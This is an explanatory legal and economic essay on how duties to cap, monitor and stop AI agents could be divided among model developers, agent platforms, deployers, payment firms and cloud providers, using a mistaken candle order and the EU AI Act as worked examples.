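# Dividing the duty to limit AI agents among model developers, agent platforms, deployers and other companies

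## The companies behind an AI agent and the limits each can set

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools, with limited human supervision. For example, while a chatbot can answer a question about office chairs, an agent can also compare the sellers, fill in the order form and pay. Usually one company trains the model, another supplies the software that gives the model its tools and runs it as an agent, and a third puts the agent to use. Banks process its payments, and a cloud company runs the computers it uses. If the agent overspends, or keeps running when it should have stopped, several of these companies could have prevented it, and the legal question is which of them had a duty to do so.

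Much of the practical advice on agents is to set limits. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use agents, begins with limits on an agent's tools, autonomy and area of impact. Such a limit is a bound, and a legal obligation to set, maintain or check one is a bounding duty. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform it chooses, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may hand work to other agents. If nobody decides these things before the agent starts, the agent will decide them as it acts.

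### One purchase, followed through the chain

In a more modest case, a retailer of household goods lets an agent restock its shops on a budget of €20,000 a month. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. It rents the agent from an agent platform, the company whose software gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. The platform sends its requests to a model developer, which trained the model and sells access to it. A bank has issued the agent a virtual card on one of the card networks, and a cloud provider hosts the platform's software. These companies form the chain. IMDA's chain is longer, with separate places for tool suppliers and for firms that build agents on someone else's platform, but five links are enough to begin with. Amazon's cloud division already lets customers give agents a budget and rules for choosing software on its marketplace,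 as Shao reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026).

Early one morning, the agent finds that a scented candle is running low. The retailer sells about 400 a month. The wholesaler sells them in cartons of twelve at €36 a carton, so the right order is 34 cartons, for €1,224. The agent confuses candles with cartons and tries to order 400 cartons, for €14,400.

The mistake begins at the model developer. The platform's software sends the retailer's instructions, the stock figures and the wholesaler's price list to the developer's servers, and the model returns text requesting the ordering tool with a quantity of 400. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) says that a model developer can observe the input, output, time, session and account for each request to the model. It cannot see the tools, the software around the model or anything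 the agent does in the outside world. The developer may therefore have a complete record of the request for 400 cartons, but it learns whether the order went through only if the platform sends the result back to the model. The developer can slow, suspend or close the account. These are blunt measures, especially if the account belongs to the platform, because suspending or closing it also stops the agents of all the platform's other customers.

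The agent platform turns the text into an action. It does this through the harness, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the software providing the control loop, tool execution and turn management. The platform can see the wholesaler, item, quantity and price before the order is sent, and it can hold the order. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents, uses a gateway that suspends a risky action and shows a human reviewer the requester, the reason and the exact details. The reviewer's approval covers that one action and then expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for another. But the platform has no reason to suspect an order for 400 cartons of candles, because some retailers do buy that many.

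The wholesaler's checkout then charges the card, and the card network sends the bank a request for approval. The payments company Stripe issues cards for agents, and the sample request in its *Issuing for agents* contains the amount, the seller's name, category, city and country, and any notes the customer attached to the card, but no list of goods. The bank therefore sees €14,400 going to a wholesaler in a permitted category, early in the month and within a €20,000 limit. It could decline the payment or freeze the card, but it sees no reason to. The cloud provider sees even less, only running machines, network traffic and a bill. It can switch the machines off, but one order of candles would barely change what it sees.

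Only the retailer knows that it sells 400 candles a month, and nobody there is awake to catch the mistake. A limit of €2,500 per order, set on the card or in the platform's settings, would have caught it, and so would a rule requiring a person to approve larger orders.

### Five kinds of bound

The monthly budget was a real limit and it did not help, which is a reason to separate the things a limit can restrict.

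- A task bound fixes what the agent is for: reordering lines the shops already stock, say, and nothing else. Deployers usually write it as an instruction to the model, which makes it the easiest bound to set and the least dependable. IMDA advises against relying on instructions where a technical barrier can do the job.
- A bound on tools and permissions fixes which systems the agent can reach and what it can do there. The purchasing agent might read the stock database without being able to change it, and order from approved wholesalers only.
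- A spending bound caps money, per purchase or over a period. It can also cap the cost of running the agent itself, since each request to the model costs something.
- A running-time bound caps how long the agent works, or how much it does in one session. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives each agent and session a budget for tool use, for changes made within a time window and for the volume of text the model processes. An agent stuck in a loop hits such a cap even if it never buys anything.
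- A stopping bound names the conditions under which the agent must halt or hand over to a person: a price 20% above the last order, perhaps, or an approver who does not reply.

Limits don't give an agent good judgment, but they can reduce the losses from its mistakes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model developer Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A spending limit would have capped the cost of the fish. Preventing the PlayStation giveaway would have required a limit on discounts, which restricts how the agent uses a tool it is allowed to have.

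The table shows who can do what to each bound in the candle case. Observing a bound means seeing whether the agent is keeping to it. Overriding a bound means changing or canceling one that another company set, or cutting the agent off regardless of it.

| Bound | Who can set it | Who can observe it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Retailer, in its instructions; agent platform and model developer, by ruling out kinds of use | Retailer and agent platform; model developer, as text only | Agent platform, by changing or refusing the instructions; model developer, by training the model to refuse |
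| Tools and permissions | Retailer, from the options the agent platform offers | Agent platform; retailer, through the platform's logs; model developer, only the model's requests for tools | Agent platform, by disconnecting a tool; whoever runs the connected system, by withdrawing access |
| Spending | Retailer, on the card or in the platform's settings; bank, through its own ceilings | Bank (amount and seller); agent platform (the order); retailer (both, usually afterwards) | Bank, by declining a payment or freezing the card; agent platform, by blocking the order |
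| Running time | Retailer and agent platform; model developer, through caps on use of the model | Agent platform; cloud provider (machine hours); model developer (number and timing of requests) | Agent platform, cloud provider or model developer, by cutting the agent off |
| Stopping | Retailer and agent platform | Agent platform; retailer, if an alert reaches someone | Agent platform, by halting or restarting the one agent; the others, only by withdrawing their own service |

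The retailer can set something in every row, but everything except the card limit takes effect through software the agent platform wrote.

### Where knowledge and control come apart

The candle order went wrong because the company handling the order at that moment was not the one that knew enough to object. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds the same split in knowledge along the whole chain. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, and the users who do know may be unaware of the failures. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It similarly describes an agent that a business assembles on a platform such as HubSpot's as a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of which fully controls or sees the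 other's contribution.

Reed and colleagues cite an argument that a company can coherently answer for a risk only if it has both knowledge and control at the same time, and few companies in an agent's chain would have both. A limit relaxes this requirement because it lets one company's knowledge work through another company's controls. When the retailer sets a €2,500 limit on the card, the bank can enforce it without knowing anything about candles. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, that works the same way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and the hardware blocks any action outside the authorised limits, whatever the agent's reasoning.

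This works only if the controls hold, and controls on spending are much stronger than the others. Stripe offers limits per purchase and per month, restrictions by type of seller, and cards that expire after a single use. Even with these limits, Stripe's own example has a seller collecting $92 on a purchase approved at $75, and the customer must then dispute the charge. Controls inside the agent are weaker. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found almost no deterministic enforcement, meaning fixed rules that block an action whatever the model produces. Most of the agents did let users edit or withdraw permissions already given. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined, but none for four that act on their own. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment,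 so a retailer that wanted to halt one candle order might have to halt all its purchasing.

Deployers, in turn, need to know how models can fail. A retailer that has never heard of models confusing units with cartons has little reason to set a limit per order. The model developer may be unable to warn it because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, some risks arise only once a model is part of a particular agent with particular tools.

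### Duty beforehand, liability afterwards

In law, being "responsible for the agent" can mean having a bounding duty or being liable for harm. A bounding duty is a duty to limit what the agent can do, and it applies before anything goes wrong. If the law required a limit on each order, a retailer whose agent had no such limit would be in breach from the first day, even if every order were correct, and a regulator could act at once. Liability arises after a harm and determines who pays for it. It requires an injured party, a loss and proof connecting the loss to the defendant.

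Suppose the agent checks one wholesaler's prices so often that the wholesaler's website fails. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) describe the claims an injured party could bring under US law. A product defect claim can be brought against any company in the supply chain, usually under strict liability, which means without proof of carelessness. A claim for negligent selection or supervision can be brought against whoever chose the agent or failed to watch it. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee, but how far it extends to software is unsettled. These rules don't specify what limit the retailer should set, though the prospect of having to pay damages may lead it to set one. A company that ignored a duty to limit the agent will also find it harder to argue in court that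 it took care.

Whether an obligation comes from a contract or from law matters as much as its timing. The retailer's contract with the agent platform might promise that the platform will block any order above the retailer's limit. If the platform fails to do so, the retailer can choose whether to sue for breach. The wholesaler with the broken website ordinarily cannot sue because it is not a party to the contract, and a regulator has no standing to enforce it. The retailer may have no contract with the model developer at all. A duty set by law avoids these gaps because it can protect outsiders, and the legislator can forbid the companies to waive it by contract.

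Companies still divide many of these duties by contract. IMDA tells deployers to set out in contracts how obligations are split with their suppliers, and to reconsider the deployment where gaps remain. Gabison and Xian argue that contracts are the best place to apportion liability between suppliers and users of agents, but only after legislators and courts have made clear who starts with which rights. That condition matters because, without a legal starting point, the terms will tend to follow bargaining power, and a shop renting an agent on standard terms has little. Gardhouse and colleagues note that US software suppliers have at times pushed risk management onto their users in this way.

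### One company in several roles

One company often fills several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, wrote the software around it and hosts the virtual computer it runs on. The user must give approval at checkout. Staufer and colleagues observe that such a company can in principle coordinate safety from model to deployment, while most others build on a model they did not train. In the candle case, a combined company would see both the model's request for 400 cartons and the order itself, but it still would not know how many candles the shops sell. Combining the roles would also remove a separate company that might have checked the other's work.

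A deployer can also take on the platform's role. Seven of the 30 agents in the index have a publicly available framework or harness. If the retailer ran one of these on its own servers, it would become its own agent platform, with all of a platform's control over the agent's tools and over stopping it, but possibly none of its expertise. The duty to limit an agent therefore has to attach to the role, so that a company carries the duties of each role it fills. The EU's AI Act also assigns duties by role, though it defines the roles differently, and a company can move from one to another by changing what a system is for.

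## Testing which company should carry a duty

Several companies could have stopped the candle order. A legislator could require every company in the chain to take precautions, but precautions cost money even when nothing goes wrong, and companies usually pass that cost on to their customers. Lawyers and economists have studied for decades how to choose among parties who could each have prevented a harm. They designed some of their tests for accidents and others for fraud. A drafter needs both kinds because agents can be involved in either.

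### The cheapest cost avoider

If one party can prevent a harm more cheaply than another, the law can save money by making that party pay when the harm occurs. The party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Calabresi and Hirschoff, in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), called this party the cheapest cost avoider. They compared their approach with an older test named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under Hand's test, a court finds a defendant careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. Calabresi and Hirschoff would not have the court compare those costs itself, but only decide which party was better placed to compare them and act on the result.

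Legislators face the same choice with agents. They can make retailers liable for their agents' orders and let each retailer decide what limit is worth having, or they can cap every order at, say, €2,500, even for retailers that buy in bulk. A middle course is to require each deployer to set a cap but let it choose the figure. This suits limits that should vary from business to business, as most spending limits should.

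The cheapest avoider can differ between parts of one precaution, such as a cap on order size. The retailer can choose the amount in a few minutes, whereas the agent platform would have to study the sales of every shop it serves. But the platform can block oversized orders for every customer with software it writes once. It would therefore be sensible to require the platform to offer a working cap and the retailer to set the amount.

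*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act in people's accounts on websites, divides responsibility risk by risk. The company that supplies the agent is responsible for actions outside what the user authorised, and for ignoring a withdrawn permission or a limit on how often the agent may act. The website is responsible for careless login security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. The paper acknowledges that its model does not produce a unique liability rule, so this division is a suggestion. It also leaves nobody clearly responsible in the candle case, because the retailer authorised purchases up to €20,000 and overrode no warning. If the order counts as "unsafe automation", however, the supplier would be responsible.

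How much a company must know about the circumstances also affects the cost of its precautions. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that rules for companies far from the final use, such as chipmakers and cloud providers, are blunter than rules for companies close to it. The blunter rules suit harms that anyone can recognise without context. An order for 400 cartons of candles is harmful only in context, which is a reason to give the duty to the retailer and the platform. But the paper warns that rules close to the use require somebody to monitor particular uses, and that this may fall to firms without the resources or the incentive to do it well. A small shop with one overworked manager is an example.

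### Companies that cannot or need not pay

Making the cheapest cost avoider liable works only if the prospect of paying changes its behaviour. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) examine where this fails. They study marketplaces and social networks such as Amazon and Facebook rather than agent platforms, but the problem is the same. A person about to upload a malicious fake video can prevent the harm at no cost by not uploading it, while the social network would have to pay for staff or software to find it. The uploader is therefore the cheapest cost avoider and, in an ideal world, would be the only one liable.

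The uploader may be anonymous, abroad or short of money. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. As Spier and Van Loo explain, people who won't pay for the full harm they cause take too few precautions and do too much of the harmful activity. Agents could make the problem worse, since a deployer with very little money can have them place orders with hundreds of suppliers at once.

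Liability can fail even when the defendant is rich. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that victims bear the loss first and must then seek compensation through a process that may be slow and expensive. If a faulty agent costs ten thousand small sellers €3 each, the damage totals €30,000, but no single seller has a reason to sue. A duty to limit the agent beforehand doesn't depend on anyone suing.

Some companies would take precautions without legal pressure. Spier and Van Loo distinguish victims who use a platform from bystanders who do not. A platform has some reason to protect its users, because users who suffer harm may leave. It has much less reason to protect bystanders, who bring it no revenue, so the case for liability is strongest when they are the victims. In the candle case, the retailer loses its own money and can switch to another platform. The wholesaler whose website fails under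 an agent's repeated price checks is not the agent platform's customer, so it has no business to withdraw.

Polinsky and Shavell argued in 2010 that, for widely sold products, government oversight and buyers' willingness to pay for safety already give sellers strong incentives to make them safe, so product liability may add little except legal costs. Spier and Van Loo reply that this holds for mature industries with transparent practices and sophisticated customers, but that the argument is weaker where users can't observe how safe a service is or tend to underestimate its risks. They doubt that compulsory disclosure would solve this, because people often ignore disclosures. Their reply seems right for agents, at least for now, because a retailer choosing between two agent platforms can quickly compare prices but can't easily tell which platform's spending cap would hold.

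The evidence on whether liability makes products safer is thin. Spier and Van Loo cite a study of many industries by George Priest that found no connection between the growth of product liability lawsuits and accident rates. Smaller studies of aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines also found no clear effect. Other economists call this research suggestive at best, because regulation and much else changed during the same years.

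Copyright offers better evidence that legal pressure can make a company build controls. Since 1998, US law has protected platforms such as YouTube from copyright claims only if they did not know of an infringement and removed it quickly once told. Spier and Van Loo report that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automated. Many commentators think platforms now remove lawful material as well. So the law produced controls, but the number of actions does not show whether they did more good than harm.

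### Kraakman's conditions for gatekeepers

When the wrongdoer is out of reach, the law can turn to companies whose help the wrongdoer needs. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Kraakman had in mind professionals such as accountants and lawyers. With AI agents, the gatekeeper might be a bank that declines a payment or an agent platform that closes an account.

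Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such liability, and *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applied them to internet companies. If a fraudster has agents order goods on credit from hundreds of wholesalers and never pays, each condition becomes a question about the chain of companies behind the agents.

- Practicable penalties cannot deter serious misconduct. Would a penalty on the deployer be enough? It probably would for the candle retailer, which has shops, stock and a bank account. It would do little to a fraudster using a false name in another country.
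- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate. Would the company stop the agent without a legal duty? A payment firm that has to refund fraudulent purchases has a reason to. An agent platform that charges for each action may earn more from the fraudster than from an honest customer.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever else the market offers. Can the deployer go round the company? A fraudster whom one platform rejects can try another. He could also run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, with a free harness on his own computer. A duty on agent platforms would then achieve little unless some other company, such as a payment firm, also stood in the way.
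- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Can the company tell a bad order from a good one without great expense? An agent platform can see the orders and compare them across wholesalers. A cloud provider would have to inspect its customers' data to learn that there were any orders at all.

Kraakman also considered harm to innocent third parties. A bank that declines every unusual order from an agent will stop some fraud, but it will also block legitimate purchases, such as a toy shop's order of extra stock for Christmas.

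These conditions assume that somebody is trying to get past the gatekeeper, but the retailer in the candle case wanted its limits to work. Such a retailer has no reason to move to a platform with weaker limits unless the existing ones get in the way of its business. How easily a deployer can bypass a company therefore matters much more for deliberate misuse than for accidents. An open-weight model that anyone can run at home weakens the case for requiring platforms to stop fraudsters, but not the case for requiring them to protect honest retailers from their own mistakes.

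### Asking a gatekeeper for the right thing

A gatekeeper can do more than refuse service. As Zittrain explains, Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who turn away people who show simple warning signs, and chaperones, who know a client well and watch its conduct over time. Chaperoning is the most demanding job, but an agent platform could plausibly do it because it handles each action as it happens. A cloud provider could act as a bouncer by closing the account of a customer whom a court had identified as a fraudster, but it knows too little about its customers to be a chaperone.

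Two American cases from the 1990s show how a legal test could discourage companies from exercising control. CompuServe and Prodigy were early online services whose subscribers posted allegedly defamatory statements. One court treated CompuServe as a passive distributor, like a bookseller, and did not hold it liable. Another treated Prodigy as a publisher, with more responsibility for what appeared, because it screened its message boards. Zittrain notes that the second court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive as a result. Similarly, if the law placed duties only on agent platforms that already check their customers' orders, a platform could escape those duties by removing the checks. It is safer to base the duty on the control a company could reasonably exercise, whether or not it does so today.

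Strict liability raises a different difficulty. A gatekeeper that must pay for its customers' wrongs will raise its prices, and *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) shows that this can drive out only the law-abiding customers. Suppose an agent platform has 90 honest customers and 10 fraudsters, and the law makes it compensate anyone they harm. It expects to pay €50 a year for each honest customer, whose agents sometimes make mistakes. Each fraudster steals €2,000 a year, but victims claim only half of it, so the platform expects to pay €1,000 for each fraudster. It cannot tell the two groups apart, so it adds the average, €145, to everyone's yearly fee. If the service is worth only €100 a year more than its usual price to each honest customer, all 90 leave. The extra charge on the ten fraudsters then rises to €1,000, but they stay because each still makes €1,000 a year after paying it.

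The result changes if the platform can recognise fraudsters. Suppose it can check each of the 100 customers for €20 and turn the ten fraudsters away. The extra charge for the others falls to about €72, and they stay. Hamdani also acknowledged that greater liability induces gatekeepers to monitor their clients and prevent misconduct. Strict liability is therefore more defensible for a company that can tell its customers apart at low cost than for one that can respond only by raising everybody's price.

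A gatekeeper may also refuse too much. Hamdani argues in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that internet service providers' incentives differ from their users', so full liability would lead to excessive censorship. Providers would bear the harm from anything they let through, but most of the loss from anything they wrongly blocked would fall on their users. A bank would face similar incentives if it were liable for every bad order an agent placed. It earns a small fee on a good order for €1,224 and could lose the full amount on a bad one, so it would decline orders that a retailer would gladly have accepted despite the risk.

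Even without these side effects, the case for adding a gatekeeper is hard to prove. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if combining it with wrongdoers' own liability deters misconduct more cost-effectively than the alternatives. That depends on many conditions that are difficult to establish. He also notes that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch, and that when several work on one transaction, they can leave gaps or duplicate each other's work.

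### Choosing a set of companies

Tests applied to one company at a time miss this last problem. The value of a precaution depends on what the other companies already catch, and a simple model can take this into account. Let p be the chance that an agent causes a certain harm in a year, and H the size of that harm. For each company, c is the yearly cost of its precautions and e is the share of the harm they prevent. If the precautions work independently, each company lets through a share of (1 − e). For any set of companies with duties:

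total cost = sum of c + p × H × product of (1 − e)

Both the sum and the product run over the companies in the set. The best set is the one with the lowest total.

The figures in this example are invented. Without precautions, there is a 2% chance each year of €100,000 in harm, so the expected harm is €2,000 a year. The model developer can prevent 30% of that expected harm for €50, the agent platform 80% for €80, the deployer 70% for €200, and the payment firm (the bank in the candle case) 50% for €20.

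| Companies with a duty | Cost of precautions | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Payment firm | €20 | €1,000 | €1,020 |
| Agent platform | €80 | €400 | €480 |
| Agent platform and payment firm | €100 | €200 | €300 |
| Agent platform, payment firm and model developer | €150 | €140 | €290 |
| All four | €350 | €42 | €392 |

Of the sixteen possible sets of companies, the platform, payment firm and developer together are the cheapest. Adding the deployer makes the agent safer but raises the total cost by €102, because its precautions cost €200 and prevent only €98 of harm, 70% of the remaining €140. If the deployer were the only company with a duty, the same €200 would prevent €1,400 of harm. In general, giving one more company a duty is worthwhile only if its precautions cost less than the harm they prevent after the other companies have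 taken theirs.

The table also shows that "cheapest cost avoider" is ambiguous. The payment firm has the cheapest precautions and prevents the most harm per euro. But if only one company could have a duty, the total cost would be €1,020 with the payment firm and €480 with the platform, so a drafter who compares only the cost of precautions would choose the wrong company.

The form of the obligation also matters. If the platform alone has a duty to take precautions, it has €80 to recover from its customers. If it is also strictly liable for all the remaining harm, it has €480 to recover, and honest customers are more likely to leave. If it has only the duty, the victims bear the other €400 unless another company is liable for it.

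The best set of companies also depends on the agent. If the harm were €1 million instead of €100,000, duties on all four companies would be cheapest, at €770. This is a reason to place duties on more companies for an agent that can move large sums than for one that restocks candles. With the original harm of €100,000, the developer's duty saves only €10, so it would be better to leave the developer out if its precautions cost €61 instead of €50. Real estimates will rarely be accurate enough to establish a difference that small.

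### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula applies only if companies catch harms independently of one another. Suppose the payment firm and the platform both check the same €2,500 cap, and the payment firm catches only harms that the platform also catches. Using both now costs €500, compared with €480 for the platform alone, so the payment firm's duty adds €20 of cost and no safety. The cheapest set becomes the platform and the deployer, at €400, even though the deployer's duty was not worth its cost in the first calculation.

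If the payment firm instead caught everything the platform missed, no expected harm would remain and the total cost would be only €100. The total can therefore range from €100 to €500 with the same individual success rates, depending on how the two companies' checks overlap. This makes it worth giving them different things to check, such as quantities for the platform and sellers for the payment firm.

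Sometimes one company's precaution is useless without another's. A cap, for example, works only if someone enters a figure and software enforces it. The formula cannot represent this dependence because it gives each company a separate success rate. The platform's 80% in the example assumes that the deployer has filled in the settings. Tuch, in *Multiple Gatekeepers*, found a similar weakness in research on corporate fraud, which had assumed either a single gatekeeper or several that could each deter fraud alone. He extended the theory to gatekeepers whose effectiveness depends on each other, and suggested reforms that would compel them to cooperate. For agents, this favours matching duties that require the deployer to supply a figure and the platform to enforce it.

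Another assumption is that each company will take its precautions. Suppose a deployer with €10,000 of assets is the only company liable, and no other company takes any care. It can't lose more than €10,000, so its expected loss is 2% of that, or €200 a year. Precautions that prevent 70% of the harm would save it €140 but cost €200, so it doesn't take them. A deployer able to pay the full €100,000 would save €1,400 and would take them. The break-even point is about €14,300 of assets.

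A bounding duty can influence this deployer because a regulator can enforce it before any harm occurs. If the deployer faced a one-in-four chance of inspection each year and a €1,000 fine for having no cap, its expected annual fine would be €250, which is more than the €200 cost of compliance. It could also afford to pay the fine. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, which favours frequent checks over enormous penalties. Compulsory insurance, or making a richer company jointly liable, could also help when a deployer can't pay for the harm it causes.

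*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that where several parties can each reduce a harm, a party exempt from liability may invest too little in preventing it. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. A company can be free of a duty and still be liable, so the deployer can be left out of the cheapest set without being exempt from liability. Suppose the deployer has no duty to take precautions but must pay for the €140 of expected harm that remains after the other three take theirs. If its precautions would reduce that harm by €98 but cost €200, it will rightly take none. If it knows a way to take them for €60, it will do so, even if the legislator doesn't know that way exists. Calabresi and Hirschoff saw this advantage in leaving the calculation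 to the party with the best information.

### What to ask about each company

A drafter will rarely have figures as neat as these. The same reasoning works with rough answers, as long as the drafter asks about each kind of limit separately, because the best company to cap spending may be a poor choice for stopping an agent stuck in a loop.

- Ability: how much of the harm could this company stop that the others would miss? A company that can only repeat another's check adds little, and one that can act only by closing a whole account may do more damage than the agent would.
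- Knowledge: can it tell a harmful action from a normal one? If not, could another company supply the missing figure, as the retailer does when it enters its own cap?
- Cost: what would the precaution cost, including the good orders it would block and the customers that higher prices would drive away? A company that can build one control for thousands of customers will often have an advantage here.
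- Incentive: would it act without a duty? It is less likely to do so if the victims are outsiders or if it earns money from the harmful activity. The drafter should also check that somebody could discover a failure to comply.
- Solvency: could it pay for the harm, and could a court reach it? If not, liability alone will be too weak, and the law needs a check before the harm or a duty on another company.
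- Ease of going round it: could a deployer who dislikes the limit switch to another supplier or run the software itself? For deliberate misuse, an easy way round can defeat the duty entirely. For accidents, it matters only if honest deployers find the limit irritating enough to leave.

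## Working out each company's role under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no category for AI agents and no role for agent platforms. It regulates AI models and AI systems, and a company's duties depend on what it does with either. Working out those duties for a particular agent requires answering five questions: whether it contains a general-purpose AI model, whether it is an AI system, who its provider is, who its deployer is, and whether the system is high-risk. For the candle agent, the first four take a few minutes to answer. Whether the system is high-risk is harder to determine, and most of the Act's duties depend on it.

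### Models, systems, providers and deployers

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many different systems. The large language models behind most agents meet this definition. A model developer becomes the provider of such a model when it puts the model on the EU market, even if it has no office in Europe. Providers have heavier duties for models classed as carrying systemic risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission's help-desk answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation. A developer may therefore take on heavier duties partly because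 its model is good at running agents.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A model on its own is not an AI system, but according to the European Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface, which makes the whole an AI system. The rules for models and the rules for systems then both apply, often to different companies. The Commission says only "typically" because the law does not define an agent, and it calls its thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

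The provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In the candle case, the provider is the agent platform, which rents out the finished agent. It would be the provider even if it charged nothing, because the Act also covers free supply in the course of business. A company can also put a system into service for its own use, so a retailer that builds an agent from a free harness and runs it on its own servers is both provider and deployer.

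Many platforms supply only templates, connections and hosting, and the customer assembles the agent. The Act's definitions don't specify how much assembly makes the customer the system's developer. The answer matters little if the agent only does a low-risk task, such as buying candles.

Under the Act, a deployer is a person, company, public authority or other body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The retailer is therefore a deployer. The Act's duties on deployers would not apply to a parent who uses an agent to buy the family's Christmas presents, even if the agent emptied the family's bank account.

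The bank and the cloud provider have no role under the Act for the candle agent. The bank may use its own AI to detect fraud, but that is a separate system with its own provider and deployer. If either company supplies a tool or service for a high-risk system, it must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help it will give. Otherwise the Act imposes no duties on them, even where a payment firm's precautions would cost less than those of any other company in the chain.

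### Why so much depends on the high-risk label

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law covers and that needs an independent assessment before sale, such as some medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its intended use appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

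A purchasing agent is very unlikely to be a safety component. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrows that term. According to its preamble, a system intended only for automation, convenience or efficiency does not perform a safety function.

Annex III probably doesn't cover the purchasing agent either. Nannini and colleagues sorted common kinds of agent by what they do and which laws apply. In their scheme, an agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment. An agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payment is high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness. The purchasing agent is much closer to the invoice agent.

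Some rules still apply to it. The Act bans certain practices, including harmful manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, people who deal directly with an AI system must be able to know that it is one, which would matter if the agent wrote to the wholesaler's sales staff. Providers and deployers must also help their staff learn about AI. But none of these rules obliges anyone to cap an order, require approval for a large one or stop an agent stuck in a loop.

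The amount of money an agent controls does not affect whether the Act classifies it as high-risk. Annex III covers an agent that ranks applicants for a single Saturday job, but not one that spends €20 million a month on household goods. This is because the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a business losing money on surplus stock is not the kind of harm Annex III addresses. A drafter who wants spending limits on purchasing agents will therefore have to look beyond the high-risk rules.

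The boundary is less clear when an agent buys services from individuals. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists tools for "access to self-employment" among the high-risk uses. When an agent reads the profiles of freelance window dressers and picks one, the task is closer to recruitment than choosing between candle wholesalers is, even if the retailer's accounts record both as purchases.

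A provider can sometimes treat a system as not high-risk even though its use appears in Annex III. The system must pose no significant risk and do something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. This exception is of little use for agents. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that it never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, and that a system producing a specific recommendation does not count as preparatory. Dividing the work among several agents does not help either. For example, one agent might extract dates from CVs, another compare them with the job advertisement and a third book interviews. The first might look preparatory on its own, but draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026 treat systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, according to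 the law firm Arthur Cox.

### General-purpose agents and the draft guidelines

All this assumes that the platform sells the product as a purchasing agent. Many platforms sell an agent that can do almost any office work and let the customer decide how to use it. The Act classifies such a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider could therefore hope to avoid the high-risk rules by adding a sentence to its terms of service ruling out high-risk uses.

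The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would largely prevent this. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, and the system will be high-risk. A disclaimer does not help if the provider's examples or advertising promote a use it forbids. Any limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

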